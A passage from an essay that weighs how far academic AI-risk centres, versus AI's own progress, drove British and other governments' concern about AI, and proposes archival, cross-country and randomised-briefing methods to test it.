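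These polls show that concern can spread far beyond the academic literature, but they don't show where it started. A journalist who interviews Russell may pass his argument on to a million people who have never heard of his centre. Pollsters also name the danger in their questions, and the surveys of AI researchers showed that this produces more concern than asking people what worries them most.

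By 2026 people arguing for government action could point to the technology itself. *Red warning light*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S about the country's new AI safety institute, gives reasons for alarm including rapidly growing capabilities and AI agents "that we don't yet have controls for". It also reports that a UN scientific panel is worried about inequality and the concentration of power. Governments take AI more seriously than they did in 2016, but much of their concern is still about dangers other than extinction.

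### What a fair estimate would need

It may be impossible to give the universities a percentage of the credit. Suppose officials would have ignored every warning until AI became impressive, and would then have worried only about jobs and fraud if nobody had written about losing control of it. Then the progress in AI and the writing were both necessary, and it makes no sense to assign 40% of the credit to one of them.

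Historians could still check early drafts of the 2021 strategy and related emails, which might show who proposed the passage on general AI and whether ministers asked where that person worked. The invitation lists for the 2014 report and the UN event would show who else the organisers had considered.

Comparing countries would also help. Cotton-Barratt told MPs in 2016 that he knew of no academic centres studying these questions outside the network of Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and Berkeley. If governments with no such centre became worried at the same time as Britain's, AI's progress is the more likely cause. The 28 signatures in 2023 are some evidence for this. But Britain, which had most of that network, called the summit. Ideas also cross borders, so no country is a perfect control.

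The effect of a university's name is easier to test. Researchers could give officials the same briefing on AI risk, attribute it at random to Oxford, a charity or an AI company, and ask how seriously they took it. The answers would show how much the name matters now, though it may have mattered more in 2014, before officials could try ChatGPT for themselves.
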